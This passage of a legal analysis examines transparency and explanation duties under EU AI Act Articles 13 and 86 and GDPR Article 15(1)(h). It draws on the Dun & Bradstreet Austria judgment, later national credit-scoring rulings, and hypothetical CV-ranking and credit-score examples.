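However, Panigutti and colleagues analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, whose list of contents for the instructions did not yet include items (iv) and (vii). Their conclusion therefore needs checking against the final text.

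The opposing view is that an opaque model cannot comply, however good its manual. It draws on an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Rudin was writing about good practice, before the Act existed. But there is a legal case to build on it, and it is better than its critics may expect:

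- Paragraph 1 concerns how the provider designs and develops the system. Instructions are the subject of paragraph 2, so if good instructions were enough, paragraph 1 would add nothing.
- The thing that must be transparent is the system's operation. Error rates describe its results.
- Recital 72 speaks of understanding how the system works, and recital 27 describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability".

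Some practical guidance takes a similar view. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from a German technology association that sells consulting on the subject, concludes that Article 13 requires "clear explanations" and links it to making a system's internal logic understandable to deployers, though the article contains neither phrase.

The wording as a whole fits the reading of Panigutti and colleagues better. Paragraph 1 requires enough transparency to interpret and use outputs, and "interpret" need not mean "explain". The US standards agency NIST, whose definitions Schnurr uses, relates interpretability to the meaning of an output in the context of the system's purpose, and explainability to the underlying mechanisms. The Act itself uses "explain" in item (iv), but adds "where applicable", which would be pointless if every high-risk system had to be able to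 explain its outputs.

The Act also provides for companies to build high-risk systems on general-purpose models, and requires the makers of those models to supply documentation for this purpose. These provisions suggest that the Act was not meant to ban language models from recruitment. The recitals cannot create a duty, and recital 27 summarises voluntary ethical principles from 2019.

Paragraph 1 must still add something to paragraph 2, but a provider can make a system's operation more transparent without making its model explainable. Suppose the tool displays Ana's score as 0.7134, or gives her 0.71 in the morning and 0.66 in the afternoon for the same CV. No manual would make such scores easy to interpret. Paragraph 1 obliges the provider to change the tool, for example by showing broad bands instead of decimals, or by removing the random variation. The provider can do this without knowing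 why the model prefers Ben.

The harder case is a firm that has both versions, finds them equally accurate and sells the language model. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" degree of transparency, and an authority could reasonably want to know why the firm gave some away for nothing. The firm will usually answer that the versions are not equally accurate. Schnurr finds that interpretable models do relatively well on tables of data and much worse on text, which is what a CV is. (Rudin and others dispute that interpretability generally costs accuracy. There is also some evidence that people predict the outputs of certain supposedly interpretable models no better than those of black boxes, or even worse.)

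### The CERRE analysis

Schnurr's own position is close to that of Panigutti and colleagues but allows for exceptions. He distinguishes broad interpretability, which means understanding how a system works in general, from narrow interpretability, which means understanding why it produced a particular output. According to Schnurr, information about a system's characteristics, limitations and risks is generally enough for Article 13. Providers would need interpretable models or post-hoc explanations only where these are necessary to address serious risks in a particular field. Guidelines or standards for that field should specify when this is the case, taking into account whether the methods work there and how much they reduce accuracy.

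He suggests that providers base the instructions on model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model's uses, training data and test results that many developers already publish. Providers would have to extend them to cover the whole system, including any processing around the model. When they release a new version, they should list the changes in its known risks as well as its features. He also recommends considering a measure of uncertainty where explanations are unreliable.

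This is sensible advice, but one step in the argument is weak. Schnurr reasons that general information is enough because it can help people infer why a model produced a specific output. But a recruiter could memorise the whole model card, including every error rate, and still have no idea why Ana scored 0.71. General information is enough only if interpreting a score means knowing how much to rely on it. That is the better reading of Article 13, but Schnurr's conclusion then depends on this reading rather than on the reason given.

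CERRE's members include companies with an interest in the answer. The organisations that supported or contributed to the project include Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com and two national telecoms regulators, though CERRE states that none of them is responsible for the paper.

### Eight experts on explainability

Little research exists on how practitioners understand these duties. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 specialists in law, policy and AI development, and interviewed the eight who agreed. The interviewees included a legal researcher, a data engineer, two consultants, the head of an AI training company and two scientists who work on language technology and explainable AI. All were based in Europe and had at least five years of experience. Two researchers attended each video interview between December 2024 and March 2025, then sorted the answers into themes.

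The interviewees said there was no agreed definition of explainability, and most thought that an explanation has to suit its audience. One considered common tools such as SHAP, which calculates each feature's contribution to an output, "too technical for most end-users". Several complained that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Others said that models lose accuracy when they become more interpretable, or that companies lack the staff to use explanation tools properly. They feared that firms would give superficial explanations just to satisfy the rules. They suggested remedies including sector-specific rules, pairing accurate models with simpler ones that explain them, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out a system under an authority's supervision.

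These interviews are not good evidence that Article 13 mandates explainable models. The interview guide told participants that under the article, providers must ensure that a system's "operation and outputs are explainable to relevant stakeholders". The article does not contain those words, and someone who has just heard them is likely to discuss how to explain models rather than whether the law requires it. Eight volunteers, some recommended by others, are also a small basis for general claims, though Dhaini and colleagues report that no new themes appeared in the later interviews. The high-risk requirements did not apply yet, so no participant could describe what an authority had accepted or rejected.

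The fear of superficial explanations is still worth taking seriously, because a firm that does not know what the law requires will be tempted to add a chart that looks like an explanation. Uncertainty about the rules also came up in a separate set of 15 interviews in autumn 2025. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports that both companies and civil society groups called for timely guidance and harmonised standards, and lists "vague compliance" among the Act's likely effects.

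### Whether guidelines or standards settle the meaning

As of December 2026, neither official guidelines nor a harmonised standard settles what Article 13 requires. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover which systems are high-risk under Article 6 and do not explain Article 13. The Commission also planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements for 2026, according to the notice reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but guidelines do not bind the courts. A harmonised standard would carry more weight, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on one for transparency. In February 2026, a single draft covered transparency, logging and human oversight, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026)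 records. By July, each subject had its own part, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed all three as under development. In November, VDE still described the transparency part as a draft. After the standard is published, the Commission must still review whether it can list it in the Official Journal, and following the standard gives no presumption of conformity before then. The draft is also not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Schnurr and the interviewed experts wanted sector-specific standards, and a general one may not settle how a recruiter's needs differ from a radiologist's.

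### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation is unfaithful if it does not match what the model did. Article 13 does not mention unfaithful explanations, but a provider could breach the article by supplying them.

Suppose the language-model version shows a written reason beside each score, and Ana's is "limited supervisory experience". The firm adds two years as a shift supervisor to her CV and runs it again. The score stays at 0.71, so the stated reason is very probably wrong. A recruiter who believes that reason, and knows that the job involves no supervision, might ignore the low score or add a few points by hand. She would be correcting a fault that the model does not have, and whatever actually lowered the score would continue to affect other applicants.

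The requirement that information be "correct" applies to the instructions for use. If the firm writes in them that the tool "shows the main reasons for each score", and it often does not, the instructions are incorrect. The firm can fix this by writing instead: "The tool shows a text generated by the model. In our tests, changing the CV on the point named in the text moved the score in 62 of 100 cases." The instructions would then be correct even though the explanations are poor.

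Rewriting the instructions does not fix the tool, because paragraph 1 applies to the reason shown beside Ana's score, which the system produces in use. A feature that misleads recruiters in 38 of 100 cases does not enable them to interpret the output. Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly. A firm in this position should probably improve the explanations or remove them, since it could not safely rely on a warning on page 40.

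It is unclear how often an explanation may be wrong, and current methods are far from perfect. Schnurr notes that many of them approximate the model with a simpler one, which may not process the input in the same way. LIME, a popular method of this kind, can give contradictory explanations for the same input. Developers can even manipulate explanations deliberately, which would be the clearest breach if detected. A 2025 study of European and German law by Fresz and others, cited by Dhaini and colleagues, found that current techniques often fall short of legal expectations, especially on fidelity.

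An authority could expose many unfaithful explanations by testing behaviour alone, as the firm did with Ana's CV. Confirming that an explanation is faithful is harder, because a change to the input can move the score for a reason other than the stated one, as with the gap and the parental leave on Ana's CV. Ruling that out may require examining the model's internals.

The firm may not be protected by not knowing that its instructions are wrong. The instructions need to disclose only risks from "known or foreseeable" circumstances, but the requirement that they be correct has no such limit. A firm that states a cause it has not verified therefore takes a legal risk. Its lawyers may advise it to give only score ranges and error rates, without reasons, which could well be enough under Article 13.

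## The Dun and Bradstreet Austria judgment on explaining a credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require someone to give the reasons for a model's output even where the AI Act lets a company withhold them. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). The case concerns a credit score and does not interpret the AI Act, but a credit agency with an opaque model has the same difficulty as the maker of a CV-ranking tool. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the Court's standard also applies to explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act.

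### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her the information that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

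D&B had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had breached the GDPR. The ruling became final, but D&B still sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that D&B had done enough, so CK challenged the City's decision in court.

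The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what information D&B had to give CK. The expert listed the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. D&B was also to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check D&B's answer. She had good reason to check, because the score D&B had sent her indicated very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal indicated the opposite.

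In 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked, among other things, whether D&B had to disclose the inputs and their influence on the score, whether the information had to be detailed enough for CK to tell whether the decision was really based on it, and what should happen if it contained trade secrets or other people's data.

The right to this information is tied to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The CJEU held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the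 score determines whether someone gets a contract, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* explains. So Ana would have this right if the retailer automatically rejected everyone with a score below 0.72. If a recruiter makes the choice, whether Ana has the right depends on how closely the recruiter follows the scores.

### What the Court held

The CJEU began with the words "meaningful" and "logic", which differ between the language versions of the GDPR. Some versions emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant and others that it must be important, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. The Czech and Polish words for "logic" can be translated as "procedure" and "principles". The Court used both terms in its holding that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using someone's personal data to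 obtain a specific result.

The Court relied most heavily on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. It reasoned that a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, so the article must give her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Lawyers had debated for years whether the GDPR contained such a right.

Given the same purpose, a company cannot answer with just a complex mathematical formula, "such as an algorithm", or with a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used, however complicated the system is.

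The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The Court's wording is cautious ("could, inter alia, find"), so a company cannot assume that any counterfactual will be enough.

A company that considers part of the information to be a trade secret or other people's personal data must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

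The company might argue that it need not submit the full algorithm to anyone, because it only has to submit information that it would otherwise owe the customer, and it doesn't owe her that. But under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can separately demand all information that it needs for its work.

### Three answers to the same customer

Suppose that a credit agency estimates the probability *p* that a customer will pay her bills. All the numbers in this example are invented.

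*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −0.6 + 0.03 × age + 0.1 × years at current address + *d*

The value *d* depends on the customer's postal district and is 0 for an average district. Mira is 30 and has lived for two years at her address, in a district where *d* is −0.5. Her *z* is −0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, which gives a score of 50 percent. The phone operator requires 60 percent, so it refuses her a contract, and she asks the agency why.

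| Form of answer | What the agency writes | Would the Court accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The two equations above, with Mira's values filled in. | No. Most customers could not make sense of it. |
| Counterfactual | "With seven years at your address instead of two, your score would have been 62 percent. In an average district it would also have been 62 percent. At the age of 44 it would have been 60 percent." | Quite possibly. The answer follows the Court's own suggestion and reveals all the data used. |
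| Plain account | "We used your age, your time at your address and your district. Our average customer is 45 and has lived for ten years at an address in an average district. Compared with her, your short time at your address lowered your score most, then your district, then your age." | Probably. Mira learns which data counted and in what way. |

A counterfactual answer that mentioned only the seven years would be true, but Mira would not learn that the agency had used her district. The Court requires that she can understand which of her data was used in the decision, so the agency could not safely mention only the change that sounds least objectionable. The best letter would probably combine the plain account with the counterfactuals.

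The plain account has a weakness too, because its ranking of factors depends on whom Mira is compared with. Compared with the average customer, she loses 0.8 from *z* for her time at the address, 0.5 for her district and 0.45 for her age. If the average customer were 60 and had lived at their address for five years, she would lose 0.9 for her age, 0.5 for her district and 0.3 for her time at the address. The formula and Mira's data are the same, but the order is reversed. The ranking therefore means little unless the agency also states the comparison it used.

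### What "actually applied" demands

The Court rejects the formula, although it is the most faithful of the three answers. Yet the words "actually applied" seem to require a true account of what the system did, and CK's case shows why they are needed. According to D&B, the favourable score it had sent her came from weighting her data equally. The Court held that if the actual profiling had led to a different result, D&B had to explain how it reached that result, so an intelligible description of some other calculation is not enough.

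This rules out explaining scores with a simpler model that imitates the one the agency uses. Suppose the agency replaces its formula with a neural network, trains a simple points table to imitate it, and explains every score from the table. The table agrees with the network on 95 of 100 customers. If Mira is one of the other five, her letter describes a calculation the agency didn't use to score her.

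A counterfactual avoids that fault. The agency changes Mira's two years to seven, runs the network again and gets 62 percent. The resulting statement is exactly true of the system that scored her, and anyone able to submit data to the network could have found it without knowing anything about the network's internals.

But a true counterfactual can still mislead someone about the general rule. Suppose the network gives Mira 62 percent at seven years and 56 percent at eight. She will conclude from the letter that a longer stay raises the score, which is wrong from the eighth year on. The agency could find this out by testing every number of years, and it should, because the Court referred to "the extent to which" a variation would have changed the result. A single number of years, however well chosen, doesn't show that extent.

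A provider may be unable to state the network's principles at all. On a strict reading, those principles are the rules the weights carry out, and complexity does not excuse a failure to explain them. If the provider doesn't know the rules, then on this reading no one could lawfully use the network for decisions of this kind. The GDPR would then require mechanistic understanding or, in practice, a return to simpler models. The Court's remark that people must be able to understand "the reasons which led to that decision" somewhat supports this reading.

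The more lenient reading is that principles are the criteria that matter to the person, namely which data counted, in which direction and how much. This reading fits the judgment better. "Principles" is a translation of the Polish word for "logic", which is weak support for a duty to trace computations inside a network. The Court also approved earlier guidelines under which companies should find "simple ways" to convey the rationale or the criteria. And Mira can do more if she knows that she didn't get the contract because of her district than if she has a description of the network's layers.

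The judgment does not settle the question, however, because it does not discuss an agency that has only counterfactuals. The Vienna court's expert had asked for D&B's formula, so the CJEU was probably thinking of a score whose rule the agency knows. An agency that knows the rule can check that its counterfactuals represent it fairly.

How much this matters depends on the inputs. With three inputs, the agency could test the network almost completely, because a computer can quickly run all 744,600 combinations of 73 ages, 51 possible numbers of years and 200 districts. The agency would then know the network's output for every customer, but not how the network computes it. It could not test every possible input to a language model that reads a year of bank transactions. It would have to guess which transactions to change, and might never try the one that mattered. Examining the model's activations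 could help the agency choose, but the judgment does not require it to do so.

The CJEU also did not give customers the means to detect a false explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information given to CK must make it possible to determine if the decision was really based on that information. The CJEU answered this question together with two others, and its answer contains no such requirement. The expert's package of formula, values and other people's scores might have allowed CK to check. Mira must instead rely on an authority or court, which could at least have someone run her data through the network again.

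### Rulings since the judgment

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade association for financial service providers that it expected a high standard of explanation. Explanations had to concern the individual case, a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and breaches could lead to fines. In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that another credit agency had given too little information about its automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. In September the data protection authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier that had refused a customer. The campaign group noyb (2025), which brought the complaint, reports that both must now explain their decisions comprehensibly.

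The most detailed application of the judgment comes from Germany. A woman applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96 percent for her, which the bank classed as a significantly increased to high risk. The bank rejected her, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. On 19 November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden decided that SCHUFA's standard information was inadequate and that the regional data protection authority had to intervene. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) summarises the ruling as finding that abstract or general information is not enough.

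PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must rank the factors by influence, starting with the strongest, and explain how changes in the data would alter the score. It must also explain why the data it used help to predict whether someone will pay. It may keep its formula, coefficients and comparison groups secret.

The duty to explain why data are predictive goes further than anything the CJEU expressly required. An agency may know from its records that people who have recently moved default more often, but not know why, and a neural network would not supply the reason. SCHUFA may also keep interaction effects secret, such as a deduction that applies only to people with two drawbacks at once. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to explain how changes would alter the score. The ruling could be appealed. SCHUFA had meanwhile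 announced a new score based on twelve criteria with published points, which customers can add up themselves, so the formula itself explains the score.

Other disputes concern who has the right to an explanation. The Munich regional court LG München II (2025) held in April 2025 that a company does not have to explain its scoring logic unless there is an automated decision under Article 22, and that it can treat the algorithm as a trade secret. Later that month, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) made it easier to prove such a decision. If a business pays for scores, the court presumes that the scores decisively influence its decisions, though a company can rebut this.

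Austria's Supreme Administrative Court is stricter. In June 2026 it set aside a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The lower court had thought it enough that such scores can lead to an automatic refusal, but the Supreme Administrative Court required a finding that an actual decision about him had relied decisively on the score and significantly affected him. Someone who only suspects that a score counted against her may therefore get no explanation, and without one she may struggle to find out whether it did.

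On the same day, the court decided that general statistical values that an agency uses in its calculation are not personal data, even if the agency selects them based on a customer's age and address. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court did not decide whether a company must disclose them under Article 15(1)(h). If *d* in the example is such a value, Mira could not demand the figure −0.5 as her personal data. She could still ask for an explanation of how her district affected her score.

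## The right to an explanation of individual decisions

The GDPR lets Ana demand an explanation only if software in effect made the decision about her on its own. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such right. According to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong or biased decisions, and existing law to deal with the rest. Negotiators added the right later, with little discussion of its implications.

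### Who can ask whom for what

The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows no changes from the Digital Omnibus. Its first paragraph sets four conditions:

- The system must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Critical infrastructure is excluded, which leaves seven of the annex's eight areas. AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, is outside the article altogether.
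- The deployer must have taken a decision "on the basis of the output" of that system.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Ana should meet all four. Annex III includes recruitment, the retailer used the ranking, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a significant effect. She need not prove any harm, because the last condition depends on her own view of the decision's impact. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025), an article in a Polish law journal, concludes that the required effects are so broad that almost every decision a high-risk system makes or helps to make has them.

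The words "on the basis of" are less clear. Recital 171 describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article does not include the word "mainly". If the recital's wording applied, a retailer could refuse to explain a decision whenever its recruiter gave the score less weight than her own reading of the CV. But a recital cannot add a condition to an article. A right to learn what role the AI system played would also be of little use to someone who first had to prove that the role was large.

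AlgoSoc worries more about Article 6(3), under which a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. A provider that classifies its product this way also takes away the right to an explanation. The CV-ranking tool cannot use this exemption, since systems that profile people always count as high-risk. A program that only converts CVs to a common layout might qualify, and if it dropped Ana's last job, Article 86 would not entitle her to an explanation.

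The retailer, not the software firm or the maker of the language model, owes Ana "clear and meaningful" explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure that led to the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The article sets no deadline or form for these explanations. Its second paragraph allows exceptions and restrictions in EU law, or in national law that complies with EU law. A member state could, for example, excuse the police from giving an explanation that would reveal an investigation.

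### Where another law comes first

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere (Article 86(3)). The most important other law here is the GDPR, and which of the two helps Ana depends on what the recruiter does with the ranking. The retailer in the example has 200 applications and ten interview slots, and Ana's score of 0.71 puts her in 64th place.

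| What the recruiter does | Where Ana's right comes from |
|---|---|
| Nothing. The software rejects everyone outside the top ten. | The GDPR |
| She reads the first 50 CVs and picks ten people. | Probably the GDPR, because nobody read Ana's CV and the ranking alone excluded her |
| She reads the first 80 CVs and weighs each one together with its score. | Article 86 |
| She reads all 200 CVs and ignores the scores. | Neither |

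AlgoSoc doubts that Article 86 adds much, because since the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment the GDPR has covered some decisions in which a human formally has the last word, as in the second row of the table. The Polish article stresses that Article 86 is broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions because it includes partly automated ones. Both points are correct, since Article 86 covers more decisions but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

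How much the AI Act's right to an explanation adds to other EU law depends on the field. It could add a lot in recruitment, since the third row describes an ordinary way to fill a job. It will add little in consumer credit. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out that Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation, which applies from 20 November 2026. That right covers any assessment of a borrower that "involves" automated processing, and the lender must explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. People who work through online platforms have a separate right under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive.

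Article 86 may come to apply to even fewer cases. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that an Austrian court has asked the CJEU whether an online shop makes an automated decision when it refuses to let a customer pay by instalments because of a credit rating. If more such refusals count as automated decisions, the GDPR will govern more of the explanations.

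AlgoSoc also expects Article 86 to help where the GDPR does not apply because a system uses no personal data. One of its examples is software that optimises the management of workers. This gap is narrower than it seems, because Annex III covers task allocation only where it depends on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, which are personal data. A better example might be a system that uses sales figures to recommend which shop to close, if the retailer then dismisses everyone who works there.

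The two laws can overlap in a single case. BEUC writes in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's right does, but elsewhere in the paper calls the rights "complementary safeguards". The words "to the extent" in Article 86 support reading the rights as complementary. If the GDPR entitles Ana to an explanation of the software's logic but not of the recruiter's reasons, Article 86 can still entitle her to those reasons.

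### Why nobody can use the right yet

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it entitles nobody to an explanation before 2 December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, does not apply to them until that date. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out that the amended Article 113 postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems, and Article 6 is in section 1.

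A 2025 working paper from the Council of the EU on the Omnibus proposal gives the same answer to a question about Article 86. The paper predates the final law, but that law postpones the same section.

Ana's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", a list that already exists, and that Parliament and Council could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. Neither argument is strong. Being listed does not by itself make a system high-risk, because Article 6(3) excludes some listed systems, and nobody can apply that test while Article 6 is suspended. Parliament and Council also had little reason to postpone an article that could not operate anyway.

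People assessed by older systems could have to wait longer. The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. If the retailer bought its tool before December 2027 and the design has not changed significantly since, it can probably refuse to give an Article 86 explanation even in 2030. The GDPR has no such exemption.

### Two letters to Ana

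By early 2028, the retailer uses a new version of the tool, built on the language model, so the exemption does not apply. The recruiter has read the first 80 CVs with the scores beside them. Ana did not get an interview and asks for an explanation. The retailer drafts this:

> We had 200 applications for ten interviews. A software tool compared each CV with the job advertisement and gave it a score between 0 and 1. You scored 0.71 and came 64th. A recruiter then read the top 80 CVs and could see the scores. She looked for experience in managing stock and leading a shift. Your CV shows experience in managing stock but does not mention leading a shift. All ten people we invited have both.

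A colleague thinks that this avoids the real question and proposes another letter:

> The tool's language model gave you 0.71 because it inferred from your year away from work that you are less committed to your career. Without that year you would have scored 0.76.

The first letter is close to what Article 86 requires, because it describes the tool's role in the procedure and gives the main reasons for the decision. The retailer could write it from the job advertisement, the list of scores and the recruiter's notes, without knowing anything about the language model. The notes are necessary because a recruiter who worked through 80 CVs in an afternoon and wrote nothing down may be unable to reconstruct why she passed over a particular candidate.

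The second letter sounds more informative but mixes a measurement with a guess. The software firm got a score of 0.76 when it replaced the line about parental leave with another year in Ana's old job, but nobody has observed the model treating the leave as a sign of low commitment. The letter also does not mention the recruiter, so Ana would not learn from it how the retailer reached its decision.

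The first letter also does not explain how much the score counted. In a formal procedure, the retailer could work this out. Suppose it averages the tool's score and a mark from the recruiter, and invites the ten people with the highest results. Among the 80 applicants, the tool's scores run from 0.69 to 0.83 and the recruiter's marks from 0.20 to 0.90. Because each counts for half, the tool's score can move the result by up to 0.07 and the recruiter's mark by up to 0.35, five times as much. Ana's mark is 0.55, so her result is (0.71 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.63. The tenth person on the list has 0.74. Even with the highest tool score among the applicants, Ana would have had only 0.69. The retailer can therefore truthfully tell her that the tool did not keep her from getting an interview at this stage, and again it needs no knowledge of the model to do so.

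Many recruiters use the scores less formally. They see 0.71 beside a name, read the CV a little faster, and cannot say afterwards what difference the score made. The retailer might find out by hiding the scores from half its recruiters for a few vacancies and comparing the two groups' choices. The hardest thing to establish about the AI system's role may then be how it influenced the recruiters, rather than how the model works.

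### Whether "main elements" reaches into the model

The case for the second kind of letter rests on the purpose of an explanation. Under Recital 171, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC argues from this that it must enable people to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight, and complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC also argues that it must help them use other laws, including those against discrimination. It therefore wants companies to disclose the system's purpose, the specific data it used, how it used them and how it arrived at the particular outcome.

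BEUC supports this with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, arguing that Article 86 grants a right with the same name as the one in that case, and that the Court's reasoning from purpose and fundamental rights also applies to Article 86. BEUC also cites an earlier CJEU case in which the police had given someone no reasons. The Court held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

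The argument from purpose is good, but the two laws require explanations of different things. The GDPR refers to "the logic involved" in automated decision-making. Article 86 refers instead to the system's role and to elements of the decision. It also distinguishes the deployer's decision from the output on which the deployer bases it. The wording that BEUC finds in both laws is only the adjective "meaningful". On the natural reading, the main elements of the decision about Ana are the retailer's reasons for not inviting her, and a score may be one of them.

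That reading is harder to accept when the score is the only reason for the decision. Suppose the recruiter has no view of her own on Ana and simply follows the 0.71. A letter that gives the score as the main element of the decision would be accurate, but it would not be a meaningful explanation. The retailer would also have to say what the score measures and which parts of the CV raised or lowered it. That requires information about the model's behaviour, but a post-hoc explanation would be enough, and the wording does not require the retailer to trace a computation.

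If a recruiter always follows the score, the decision falls under the GDPR. So the less a human contributes, the more an explanation under Article 86 would have to reveal about the model, until the GDPR applies instead. The cases where only Article 86 requires an explanation of the score are mainly those in which the score influences the decision but does not determine it.

Discrimination is the hardest test for the narrow reading. Ana may want to know whether the tool marked her down for the gap or for having a child, and she cannot tell from the first letter. BEUC's standard seems to require an answer. The retailer could learn a lot by changing "parental leave" to "travel" in the CV and running the tool again. If the score stays at 0.71, the mention of a child is probably not the cause. If it rises to 0.76, the retailer has found evidence of discrimination, which BEUC would presumably expect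 it to report to Ana, who could sue over it. The retailer may therefore prefer not to run the test, and Article 86 does not clearly require it to.

BEUC suggests that an explanation could reveal biased data or a lack of proper validation, but a letter to one person can hardly do that. Ana's letter concerns one CV, and bias usually becomes visible only across many. The retailer may not know how the software firm chose its data either. BEUC also wants guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and, if they refused to explain one, would give reasons within a short period. These proposals are meant to fill gaps in the article, and guidelines could recommend them but not make them binding.

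### What the retailer can get from the provider

The retailer could not obtain a reliable version of the second letter just by asking the software firm. Article 13 will entitle it to instructions for use, which describe the tool in general. The amended Article 25(4) obliges the maker of the language model to help the software firm, but not the firm's customers. Neither provision requires anyone to explain an individual score to a deployer. Article 86 still does not excuse a deployer whose supplier does not explain the score, so the retailer would do well to specify in the contract what help it will get.

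A contract can remove only some of the obstacles. In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by secrecy, by a lack of expertise, and by a system's complexity. The retailer faces all three. It can negotiate access to the software firm's secrets and hire somebody who understands machine learning. But the software firm doesn't know why its model prefers Ben either, so a contract requiring it to share information would not give the retailer that explanation.

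The firm has the weights of its fine-tuned model, so researchers could look for the computation that led to the decision. This would require a research project for a single applicant, with a fair chance of a partial result or none. Dirutigliano and Baldini quote the legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer, who observes that even complete information about a neural network's operations may not yield an understandable causal explanation of a single decision. He adds that one can still learn about such a system by testing one hypothesis after another. The retailer can run such tests itself if the tool lets it submit edited CVs. It should use the version that scored Ana, because testing an updated version would explain a different model.

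Even a flawless account of the computation might disappoint Ana, because models learn correlations. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention a finding that owning a dog correlates with lower creditworthiness. If the CV-ranking model learned from 5,000 past ratings that recruiters mark down career gaps, a researcher might find the computation that lowers Ana's score for hers. This would show how the gap lowered her score, but not whether people with gaps are worse at running a stockroom, which is what she would want to dispute. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 paper by three researchers in Germany which found that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

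If the retailer's letter is not enough, Ana might learn more from the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions for use. AlgoSoc suggests that people could ask a court for these under national law. Article 86 lets her write to the retailer directly, without a lawsuit, so she could start there and then use what she learns in court.

### The questions from Sofia

Only one court, the Sofia District Court, has referred questions about Article 86 to the CJEU. In case C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer who did not pay his bills. He argues that the automatic calculation of the bills falls under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025).

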